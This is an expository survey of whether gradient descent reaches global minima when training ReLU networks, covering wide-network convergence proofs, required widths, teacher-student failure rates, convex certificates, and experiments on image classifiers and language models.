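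In a layer of three units fed by three others, all 12 weights and biases are negative with probability 1/4,096, so this becomes likely only in networks with thousands of layers. A layer is much more likely to be inactive on a single given input. Bolte and Pauwels sampled random networks without biases and found that, for some shapes, whole layers were often inactive on a given input. In such a network, each unit has an even chance of being inactive if the layer below is active, so a layer of width p is then inactive with probability 2^(−p). With 20 layers of three units, at least one layer is inactive on a given input in about 93% of cases, compared with only 2% for 20 layers of ten units.

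## Proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum under added conditions

A wide network with random starting weights usually contains some useless units, but it also tends to contain every kind of unit needed to fit the data. Several proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss rely on this. Others assume that the data have special properties instead of assuming that the network is wide.

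### The one-weight network with m units

The one-weight network could not fit the examples (1, 1) and (−1, 2) because a single unit is active on only one of them. With m hidden units, no biases and all output weights fixed at 1, the network becomes

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + … + ReLU(wₘx).

Units with positive weights are active only on the first example, and units with negative weights only on the second. Let P be the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The network outputs P on the first example and N on the second, so

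L = ½ (P − 1)² + ½ (N − 2)².

Suppose a of the units start with positive weights and b start with negative weights. A step of size η adds η(1 − P) to each positive weight, so P rises by aη(1 − P). The error 1 − P is therefore multiplied by 1 − aη at each step, and the error 2 − N by 1 − bη. If every starting weight is smaller than 1/m in absolute value, and η is at most 1/m, then P never exceeds 1, N never exceeds 2, and no weight changes sign.

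Both errors shrink to zero if a and b are both at least 1. If all the units start positive, b is 0, the second error stays at 2, and the run ends with a loss of 2, as it did with one unit. If all start negative, the final loss is 0.5. When each sign is equally likely, all m signs agree with probability 2 · 2^(−m), so gradient descent reaches zero loss with probability

1 − 2^(1−m).

This is 0 for one unit, one half for two and about 99.8% for ten.

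The second unit makes a perfect fit possible, and adding more units makes a random start less and less likely to lead to a bad local minimum. But for every m, any positive weights that add up to 1 are still a bad local minimum, because all the units stay inactive on the second example when the weights change slightly.

Each weight also has to move less in a wider network. With four units starting at 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2, the positive weights each rise by 0.35 and the negative ones each fall by 0.85. With 1,000 units, half with positive starting weights and half with negative ones, no weight moves by more than 0.004.

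### Following the outputs instead of the weights

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to general data. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLUs,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ·x).

Each output weight aᵣ is set to 1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The incoming weights are initialized from a standard normal distribution, and every input has length 1. The network's output on example i is denoted uᵢ. The proof tracks these n outputs, which behave much more simply than the weights.

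Under gradient flow, example j pushes the weights of every unit active on it in the direction ±xⱼ, with a strength proportional to the error yⱼ − uⱼ. The push changes the output on example i only through units that are active on i as well. Adding up these effects gives

duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (yⱼ − uⱼ), where Hᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (share of units active on both i and j).

H is called the kernel matrix. Each entry measures how much learning one training example changes the output on another. In the earlier example with a positive units and b negative units, which has no factor of 1/√m, the matrix has a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two errors shrink at rates a and b.

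The smallest eigenvalue of H, written λ_min, is the largest number for which vᵀHv ≥ λ_min ‖v‖² holds for every vector v. It follows that

d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2 (y − u)ᵀ H (y − u) ≤ −2 λ_min ‖y − u‖².

The error therefore shrinks exponentially if λ_min stays above some positive constant. If λ_min is zero, as it is when b = 0, part of the error may never shrink.

For an infinitely wide network at its random start, the share of units active on both examples is a probability that depends only on the angle θ between the inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the resulting matrix in a form equivalent to

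H∞ᵢⱼ = cos θ · (π − θ) / (2π).

Every diagonal entry of H∞ is ½. Two inputs 60 degrees apart have an off-diagonal entry of 1/6, so the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. At one degree, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.0029, which reflects how hard it is to fit two nearly identical inputs with different targets. Du and colleagues proved that λ, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. *Convergence rates for gradient descent in the training of overparameterized artificial neural networks with piecewise affine activation* (2021) proves a similar result for every piecewise-linear activation that isn't a single straight line, assuming only that the inputs are distinct.

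### Why the kernel matrix barely changes

The matrix H changes during training only when units switch between active and inactive, and the proof shows that few units switch in a wide network.

1. If m is large enough, the starting matrix is close to H∞, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least ¾λ.
2. While the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). Each unit's weights move at a speed of at most √(n/m) times the remaining error. Over the whole run they therefore move by at most a constant times n/(λ√m), since the error starts at about √n.
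3. A unit whose weights move by at most R can switch on an example only if its starting sum there was within R of zero. For a normally distributed sum, this has probability below 0.8R.
4. So each entry of H changes by at most a constant times R on average. If R is small compared with λ/n², the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ.

Steps 2 and 4 rely on each other, but the argument is not circular. If the eigenvalue ever fell to ½λ, there would be a first time at which it did. Step 2 applies until that time, so the weights would have moved less than R. By step 4, the eigenvalue would then still be above ½λ, which is a contradiction. The eigenvalue therefore never falls to ½λ.

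The argument works only if n/(λ√m) is smaller than about λ/n², so the width m must exceed a constant times n⁶/λ⁴. The constant grows as the allowed probability of failure shrinks. With a step size η of about λ/n², each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ/2, so reaching error ε takes on the order of (n²/λ²) log(1/ε) steps. Du and colleagues also show that gradient flow converges at the same rate when it trains both layers together, at nearly the same width.

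Each step takes on the order of nmd operations for d inputs, so the whole run takes time polynomial in n, d, 1/λ and log(1/ε). The general convergence theorems for ReLU losses lack this kind of bound on the number of steps. The polynomial time bound should also hold in the bit model if we round the starting weights to enough digits and choose m to be a perfect square, because with fixed output weights each exact step adds only a limited number of digits.

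However, because the bound depends on 1/λ, it can be exponential in the bit length of the data. Two inputs separated by a small angle θ give λ of about θ/(2π), and an angle of 2^(−100) takes only about a hundred bits to specify.

### How wide the network has to be

Later work reduced the enormous width of n⁶/λ⁴. Song and Yang lowered it to n⁴/λ⁴ in 2019, according to *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022). Munteanu and colleagues proved that n²/λ² is enough, up to a constant, with the same number of steps as before.

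Munteanu and colleagues start the units in pairs, with identical incoming weights and opposite output weights, so that the network initially outputs exactly 0. Earlier proofs used the factor 1/√m to keep the starting outputs small. Pairing makes that factor unnecessary, and without it every entry of the kernel matrix is m times larger, so the outputs change m times faster. Each unit then needs to move only about n/(λm) instead of n/(λ√m). A sharper estimate of the switching allows each unit to move about λ/n, and setting n/(λm) below λ/n gives the width n²/λ². Munteanu and colleagues also note that some datasets need on the order of n units to fit, so no general bound can be lower than that.

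The width can be smaller for random inputs. *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) considers arbitrary targets and inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere, in which case λ does not shrink as the dataset grows. Razborov proves convergence, for small enough steps, when m is somewhat larger than both n and (n/d)⁴. The best earlier bound on the width, from Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, was n⁴/d³.

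The table compares these widths for 10,000 random examples with 1,000 inputs each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Source of the condition | Width | Units in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/λ⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/λ⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ² | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | n⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Razborov | larger of n and (n/d)⁴ | 10⁴ |
| As many weights as examples | n/d | 10 |

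The first three conditions apply to much more general data, so part of the improvement comes from assuming random inputs. Even so, the best width in the table is a thousand times the estimate from counting weights, and some researchers have loosely conjectured that gradient descent converges at widths almost as small as the one in the last row.

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, formalised a version of the wide-network argument in the proof assistant Lean, with every constant explicit. The theorem requires a smooth activation such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU. For 16 examples with 8 inputs each, Zhu puts the required width at roughly 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion units, using numerical estimates of λ. A few hundred million units are enough to make the starting matrix accurate, and the rest are needed to keep it from drifting during training.

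### Deep networks and the tangent kernel

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that gradient descent converges for deep ReLU networks if the width of every hidden layer exceeds a polynomial in n, the depth and 1/δ, where δ is the smallest distance between two inputs. If the starting weights are normally distributed and the steps are small enough, gradient descent reaches loss ε in a number of steps that is polynomial in n and the depth, times log(1/ε)/δ². The theorem also covers stochastic gradient descent. They did not try to make the polynomials small.

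Their central inequality states that, close enough to the random start,

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ c · L(w)

for some positive c. A stationary point in this region must have zero loss. For a smooth loss, a step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), which is now at least cL/(2β), so each step would multiply the loss by at most 1 − c/(2β). ReLU losses have no finite β. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore prove a weaker bound with an extra term for the kinks, and this term matters less as the network gets wider.

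Later proofs need only one wide layer. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer Followed by Pyramidal Topology* (2020) shows that n units in that layer are enough, but its method fails for ReLU, whose slope jumps at the kink and is zero for inactive units. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU*, avoided this problem by tracking only the output of the last hidden layer. The width this proof requires of the wide layer is linear, quadratic or cubic in n, depending on how the weights are initialized. Earlier theorems had required at least n⁸ units in every hidden layer.

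Most of these proofs use the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. For two inputs, the kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of its values on the training examples. If the weights hardly move, these gradients hardly change, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Fitting a linear model with squared error is a convex problem, so the non-convexity of the original loss does not keep gradient descent from reaching a global minimum.

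Such training is called lazy. Critics object that a network whose hidden units barely change cannot learn useful features of the data, and Razborov considers this objection at least partly fair. Real networks may therefore reach zero training loss by a different mechanism from the one in the theorems. Outside the lazy regime, the guarantees are usually weaker. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime* (2026) allows both wide and narrow layers but proves only that gradient descent comes near a stationary point.

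### Infinitely many units

In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach found an argument in which the weights do move. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models beyond homogeneous nonlinearities*, explain and extend it. The output is now an average over the units,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x),

and training changes both vⱼ and wⱼ. As m grows, a distribution over pairs (v, w) can stand in for the list of units. The output is linear in this distribution, so the squared error is a convex function of it.

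Convexity alone does not guarantee convergence, because gradient flow moves existing units and cannot create one where it is needed. This is why a run with only positive weights gets stuck in the m-unit example. Chizat and Bach avoid the problem by starting with units everywhere.

Suppose that the distribution converges to a limit that is not a global minimum. Let g(w) be the rate at which the loss changes when we add a little of a unit with incoming weights w and output weight 1. By convexity, g cannot be zero everywhere. The rest of the argument shows that some units would then grow forever:

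1. An output weight v changes at the rate −g(w), so v² changes at the rate −2v·g(w).
2. Find a region of pairs (v, w) in which v·g(w) is always below some negative number −η, and which no unit can leave. Petit and colleagues call this an escape region. Inside it, v² grows at a rate of at least 2η.
3. Because the starting distribution covers all possible pairs, a positive share of the units lies in the region. The average of v² therefore grows without bound, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges.

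Constructing the region is the difficult part. For ReLU, the construction uses the fact that doubling w doubles the unit's output. Petit and colleagues count ReLU among the activations that earlier results cover, though Du and colleagues had described Chizat and Bach's treatment of it as only formal. The 2026 extension covers smooth relatives of ReLU such as GELU and SiLU, as well as attention layers, under further technical conditions. It does not apply to ReLU because it requires an activation whose slope has no jumps.

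The theorem assumes that the distribution converges and shows that the limit is then a global minimum. For finite networks, it implies that for every ε > 0, the final loss is within ε of the lowest possible if the network is wide enough. It gives no formula for the required width and no bound on the training time, so it does not establish that training takes polynomial time.

### Few units and special data

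If the n inputs are nearly orthogonal, a number of units proportional to log n is enough. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove this in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* for gradient flow that trains both layers, using an argument close to the m-unit example. A unit can help fit an example if it is active on that example and its output weight has the same sign as the target. A randomly initialized unit meets both conditions with probability ¼, so the chance that none of m units can help with a given example is (¾)^m. The chance that this happens for at least one of the n examples is at most n(¾)^m.

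Dana and colleagues require the number of units, m, to be at least 4 log(n/p), where n is the number of examples and p is the permitted probability of failure. For 1,000 examples and a 1% chance of failure, 47 units are enough.

Two more facts ensure that each example keeps a helpful unit throughout training. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, fitting the other examples never switches off all of an example's helpful units. Gradient flow also keeps vⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² constant for each unit, so an output weight that starts larger in absolute value than the length of its incoming weight vector never changes sign. Dana and colleagues assume this initialization and note that PyTorch's default does not satisfy it. The loss then falls exponentially at a rate of at least order 1/n.

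However, random data are orthogonal enough for the theorem only if the input dimension d is at least of the order of n², or around a million for 1,000 examples. When the examples are strongly correlated, the units may all turn towards a single direction early in training and leave some examples unfitted.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study gradient descent with finite steps on similar data, for one ReLU or two ReLUs with opposite output signs. The targets can take any values within upper and lower limits on their size. With high probability, the activation pattern soon stops changing, and from then on gradient descent acts like linear regression on the active examples. Under further technical conditions, Lai and colleagues identify the global minimum it approaches. This minimum is close to the one with the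 shortest weight vectors. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the distance between the two is on the order of √(n/d).

A simple target can also take the place of high dimension. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, train two ReLUs to reproduce a linear function c·x from normally distributed inputs. A perfect fit exists because

c·x = ReLU(c·x) − ReLU(−c·x).

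But the loss also has infinitely many bad stationary points. If the first unit computes ReLU(2c·x) and the second subtracts ReLU(c·x), the network computes ReLU(c·x), which is right for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest. Both units then point the same way, like two weights of the same sign in the m-unit example. At such a point the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature.

Tinaz and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent avoids these points when it starts from small random weights. The two units first turn towards c and −c, then grow, and finally converge at a geometric rate. The number of examples only has to be proportional to the number of inputs, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of inputs.

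The theorem assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. If the signs are chosen at random, they match half the time, and in simulations by Tinaz and colleagues, only runs with matching signs got stuck. When both output weights are positive, the sum of the two ReLUs can never be negative, so it cannot match a linear function. The chance that all the signs match falls exponentially with the number of units, as in the m-unit example.

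The table collects the assumptions, with constants and logarithms left out.

| Theorem | Width | Data | Start and steps | Polynomial time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/λ⁴ | no parallel inputs | normal weights, steps of λ/n² | yes, in n, d and 1/λ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ² | λ above zero | paired units, small steps | yes, in n, d and 1/λ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | polynomial in n, depth and 1/δ | inputs at least δ apart | normal weights, small steps | yes, in n, d, depth and 1/δ |
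| Petit and colleagues | infinite | varies with the activation | units everywhere, continuous time | no bound, convergence assumed |
| Dana and colleagues | log n | nearly orthogonal inputs | larger output weights, continuous time | exponential decay, steps not counted |
| Tinaz and colleagues | 2 | normal inputs, linear target, n at least of order d | small weights, opposite output signs, small steps | yes |
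| Lai and colleagues | 1 or 2 | random inputs, d at least of order n² | fixed output signs, small steps | describes the limit |

### Why the theorems do not contradict the hardness results

Training is NP-hard when the lowest achievable loss is hard to determine. The wide-network theorems assume distinct inputs and more units than examples, so the lowest loss is known to be zero, and other polynomial-time algorithms also reach it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that training is NP-complete without such assumptions.

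For a single ReLU, the assumption that separates the easy case from the hard one is that the inputs are linearly independent, as in the theorem of Lai and colleagues. Then, for any choice of values for the sums w·x, some weight vector w produces them. The best ReLU with a positive output sign therefore fits every positive target exactly and outputs 0 wherever the target is negative, and it can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The set-cover dataset has nine distinct examples but only five weights, so the sums constrain one another, and choosing which examples to fit becomes a combinatorial problem. Linear algebra handles nearly orthogonal data and linear targets just as easily as linearly independent inputs. In each of these finite-data cases, gradient descent finds a solution that a known polynomial-time method could also find.

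The non-convergence theorem of Do and colleagues does not apply to these wide networks because it assumes the lowest possible loss is above zero. Wide networks can also contain dead units, but the other units fit every example, so no error remains for the dead units to correct.

Gradient descent can also converge to a global minimum despite the bad local minima that Yun and colleagues found at every width. The wide-network theorems show that a random starting point is very likely to have a global minimum nearby, and that gradient descent reaches it instead of a bad local minimum.

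Many networks meet the assumptions of neither the convergence proofs nor the hardness results. With 100 units, a network trained on the 10,000 random examples in the width table has ten times as many weights as examples, but it is still far too narrow for the convergence proofs to apply. The hardness results rely on specially constructed data, so they give no reason to expect that training this network will fail.

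## What training experiments show

Experiments can test the many networks that neither the convergence proofs nor the hardness results cover. But we can judge whether training came close to the global minimum only if we know how low the loss could have gone. A final loss close to zero is enough to show that it did, because squared error and the usual classification losses are never negative. Otherwise we need data that some network of the same kind fits perfectly, or a separate algorithm that computes the minimum.

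### Image classifiers and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, after giving each of its 50,000 training images a random label. They kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. Without added regularisation, every network in the paper's table reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and about the same on the random labels.

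| Network | Weights | Training accuracy on random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% |

Inception and AlexNet are standard designs for image networks. Batch normalisation rescales the sums entering a layer so that they have a standard mean and spread over each batch. The networks trained on random labels classified about 10% of new images correctly, the same as random guessing. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

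Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If a network has 100% training accuracy, with the correct class scoring highest on every example, multiplying all its scores by a large enough factor brings the loss as close to 0 as we like. Zhang and colleagues report that AlexNet and the fully connected networks also converged to zero loss, but this is only approximately true for the last network in the table. It misclassified 0.66% of the examples, and each error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so its average loss is at least about 0.0046.

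That network had only 512 hidden units for 50,000 examples. The weakest width condition for general data in the previous section, n²/λ², would require at least 10 billion units, because λ cannot exceed ½. The comparison is rough because the condition was derived for squared error and a single output, but gradient descent clearly succeeds on networks far narrower than the proofs require.

The experiment also shows that this success does not depend on a simple relation between photographs and their true labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks still fitted the labels, and training began to converge sooner than on photographs with random labels. They suggest this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which would agree with the convergence proofs, where nearly identical inputs slow training.

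Other runs are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues thought better training settings might raise this to 100%, but the run doesn't show whether any weights achieve that. AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty raises the lowest attainable value of the objective by an unknown amount, so it is unclear whether gradient descent got stuck or even the best penalised network fits the labels badly.

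### Counting failures when a perfect fit exists

In the teacher-student model, the lowest loss is zero whenever the student has at least as many units as the teacher. We can therefore measure how often gradient descent fails by counting the runs that end with a loss above zero.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of student and teacher widths up to 20. They used the same teacher networks and normally distributed inputs as in their proof that bad local minima exist. Each run continued until the gradient was almost zero. If the loss was still clearly above zero, a program checked, with guaranteed numerical accuracy, whether a bad local minimum lay nearby. It confirmed one within two millionths of the final weights in nearly every case, so these runs were trapped rather than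 slow to converge.

With equal widths, gradient descent always seemed to succeed up to 5 units. At 6 units, 0.3% of runs got trapped, rising to 34.6% at 10 and 94% at 20. Huang and colleagues later repeated the count with 10,000 starting points for each size. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at a bad local minimum.

| Teacher units | Equal width, Safran and Shamir | Equal width, Huang and colleagues | One extra unit, Safran and Shamir | One extra unit, Huang and colleagues |
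| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12.6 | 13.16 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 33.27 | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 80.3 | 77.99 | 10.1 | 18.12 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 92.54 | 49.1 | 51.46 |

Giving the student one more unit than the teacher nearly eliminates failures when the teacher is small, but helps less as the teacher grows. With two extra units, Safran and Shamir found no bad minima at any size they tried. Huang and colleagues found some in a larger sample. With 17 teacher units and 19 student units, 0.36% of their runs got trapped and 99.63% succeeded. A separate comparison of training methods in the same paper gives a success rate of only 77.5% for these widths, so the exact figure is uncertain. Training the output weights as well made no difference when the student and teacher had the same width. With 17 units each, about 13% of runs succeeded either way.

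Theory partly explains the effect of extra units. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that two extra units remove several infinite families of these minima without creating new ones. But extra units do not make the loss convex. When the widths are equal, the loss is convex near its global minima, and Safran, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) that extra units destroy this local convexity.

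The trapped networks had still learned most of the target function. With 20 units, the average loss at a bad minimum was 0.033, compared with about 3.41 for the best constant output and about 0.91 for the best linear function on the same task.

How often training fails also depends on the teacher. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) used ten teachers of each size and trained 50 students per teacher on a set of 10,000 points. They followed gradient flow for up to two hours per student, then spent up to two more hours on a method that also uses curvature. They counted a run as a success if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. Some of the larger runs produced no result in time, and they excluded these from the analysis.

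Student networks succeeded most often when the teacher's units pointed in very different directions and half of the output weights were negative. They did worst when the units pointed in similar directions and all the output weights were positive. Success was less common with more teacher units and more common with more inputs.

Some of these failures can occur only on finite datasets. If a unit's kink moves beyond the edge of the data, the unit is active on every example or on none, as in the two bad minima of the one-unit network fitted to three points. This cannot happen with infinitely many normally distributed inputs, because some inputs always lie on each side of the kink. Student networks often failed in this way when the teacher's units were similar. When the teacher's units were dissimilar, more of the failures had every kink among the data.

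Sandbrink and colleagues found that replacing gradient flow with Adam did not help, but training the output layer faster and the hidden biases more slowly raised success rates. A hidden unit whose output weight has the wrong sign tends to drift out of the data, and the adjusted training speeds give the weight time to switch sign first.

### Comparing gradient descent with a certified minimum

When the data doesn't come from a teacher network, researchers have to compute the lowest loss separately. Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen developed a convex program that does this for networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on the weights. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020), they compared the program's minimum with the losses from ten runs of stochastic gradient descent on data with one input variable. They found that gradient descent could get stuck above the minimum when the network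 had few hidden units.

Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, ran a similar test on synthetic classification data that the network could fit perfectly. The convex solver reached perfect accuracy every time, but 4 of 10 runs of stochastic gradient descent converged to worse stationary points. Failure is common in this test, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of its rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%.

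The certificate becomes weaker on larger datasets, where listing every activation pattern takes too long. Mishkin and colleagues instead sample patterns at random. They prove that the sampled program still has the correct minimum if the network is wide enough and the sample includes the patterns that the best network uses, but nobody knows those patterns in advance. If the sampled program finds a lower loss that the network can also attain, gradient descent has missed the minimum, but if the two losses agree, both may still be too high.

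*Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the minimum training loss from below by replacing the training problem with a relaxation, an easier problem whose minimum is never higher than the true one. The true minimum is unknown, but it must lie between the relaxed value and the loss that stochastic gradient descent reached, so the paper compares these two. If the relaxed value were 90% of the loss from gradient descent, for example, that loss would be at most about 11% above the true minimum.

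*Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) extends the comparison to three-layer networks made of parallel sub-networks. On synthetic data, every run of stochastic gradient descent reached the certified minimum once there were enough sub-networks. But on the paper's small real datasets, the convex program always reached a lower training objective than gradient descent.

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) measured the gap between Adam's final loss and the global minimum. The data have one input between −1 and 1, and the correct class changes at randomly chosen points. The network's width is a multiple of the number of changes, and the loss includes a small penalty on the weights. A convex program gives the global minimum L*, so the relative gap for a final loss L can be computed as L/L* − 1. The best runs reached the minimum, but the average and worst runs typically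 stayed well above it.

With a skip connection, a direct linear link from the input to the output, training consistently reached the minimum or came close to it. This may be because the skip connection can supply the linear function by which a reversed unit differs from the correct one, so the other units don't have to compensate.

*Deep-ICE* (2025) finds the network that misclassifies the fewest training examples. Its running time is polynomial if the numbers of inputs and hidden units are fixed. Its networks have significantly higher training accuracy than two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, but this doesn't prove that gradient descent fails to reach the minimum of its own loss. The number of errors has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent has to minimise a different loss, and the network that minimises that loss may misclassify more examples.

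These comparisons all use small or specially structured problems. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes that exact algorithms for two-layer networks are often intractable in practice.

### The slope at zero

If the starting weights and step size are random, the slope that software assigns to ReLU at its kink has no effect on training in exact arithmetic, with probability 1. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, tested whether this holds on real computers. They trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and batches, using slope 0 at the kink in one copy and slope 1 in the other.

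With 32-bit numbers, the two copies stayed identical until step 65, when the sum entering one of the units was exactly 0 and the copies suddenly separated. A second run with slope 0 reproduced the first one exactly, so no other source of randomness was involved. With 64-bit numbers, the copies never separated.

To measure how often this happens, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with hidden layers of 256 units. For each setting, they went through all of MNIST in batches and compared the gradients for the two slopes.

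| Precision | Settings with at least one affected batch | Median difference in affected batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 100% | 117 times the gradient for slope 0 |
| 32 bits | 40% | 25 times the gradient for slope 0 |
| 64 bits | 0% | none |

Most batches were unaffected, but the published shares of affected batches (0.05% at 16 bits and 0.0002% at 32 bits) cannot all be right. If 40% of settings have an affected batch, the share at 32 bits must be at least 0.0007% even if each of the 60,000 training images is its own batch, and at least 0.17% with batches of 256 images.

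The 40% is also much higher than would be expected with exact arithmetic. For a network of this size and 60,000 images, the bound of Lee, Park and Aiken implies that at most about 1% of all 32-bit settings are affected. Bertoin and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to rounding, which that bound leaves out.

They then trained VGG11, an image network with 11 layers, on CIFAR10 with different slopes at the kink and ten random starts for each. Without batch normalisation, test accuracy was highest for slopes near 0 and fell when the slope was more than about 0.1 from 0. Nonzero slopes also made the training loss jump around. ResNet18, which has 18 layers, was even more sensitive to the slope, and training it became almost impossible with slopes above 0.2. A fully connected network on MNIST was less sensitive than either.

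Batch normalisation removed the slope's effect on VGG11's test accuracy but not on ResNet18's, and Adam reduced the effect without removing it. A slope of 0, the usual choice, was the most reliable in these experiments. The results do not show whether any slope brings training closer to the global minimum, because nobody knows the minimum for these networks.

### Large models

The same problem is worse for large language models. These models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, and their training loss is the average cross-entropy of these predictions. The loss stays above zero, partly because the same words can continue in different ways. Suppose a passage occurs four times in the training data, followed three times by one word and once by another. The best prediction gives these words probabilities of ¾ and ¼, and its average loss is about 0.56.

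Long passages rarely repeat, however, so this argument gives a lower bound close to zero for the whole dataset. A network that memorised every text could approach that bound, but nobody knows whether a given model has weights that achieve this. The model's lowest attainable loss could be anywhere between this bound and the best loss anyone has reached.

Several training runs can end at similar losses without coming near the global minimum. In simulations by Huang and colleagues with 17 units in both networks, 29% of runs ended with two reversed units, all at nearly the same loss, while only 13% reached the global minimum. The most common final loss was therefore above the global minimum. With 20 units, about 5% of runs reached the global minimum, so ten independent runs would all miss it 59% of the time.

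Nobody appears to have measured how far a large language model's training loss is from its minimum. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These proofs cover only single-layer transformers on simplified tasks, such as linear regression from examples in the input.

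Optimisation can also fail because a training run becomes unstable, rather than because it settles at a bad local minimum. *MSign* (2026) reproduces such a failure in a small transformer language model with ordinary settings. Around step 20,000, the weight matrices in the early layers come to act mainly in a few directions, and the gradients begin to grow explosively.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) trains a model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tests whether it favors the grammatical or ungrammatical version of a sentence. For some types of sentence, the model starts to favor the ungrammatical version early in training and continues to do so. This doesn't show that training reached a bad local minimum, because the test doesn't measure training loss, and a model at the global minimum could also favor the ungrammatical version.

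OPT uses ReLU, but many later language models use related smooth functions. Meta's Llama models, for example, use SwiGLU, which multiplies the output of the smooth activation SiLU by a second weighted sum. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish which activation they use. So even a certified result about bad minima in ReLU networks would not automatically apply to the largest models in use.
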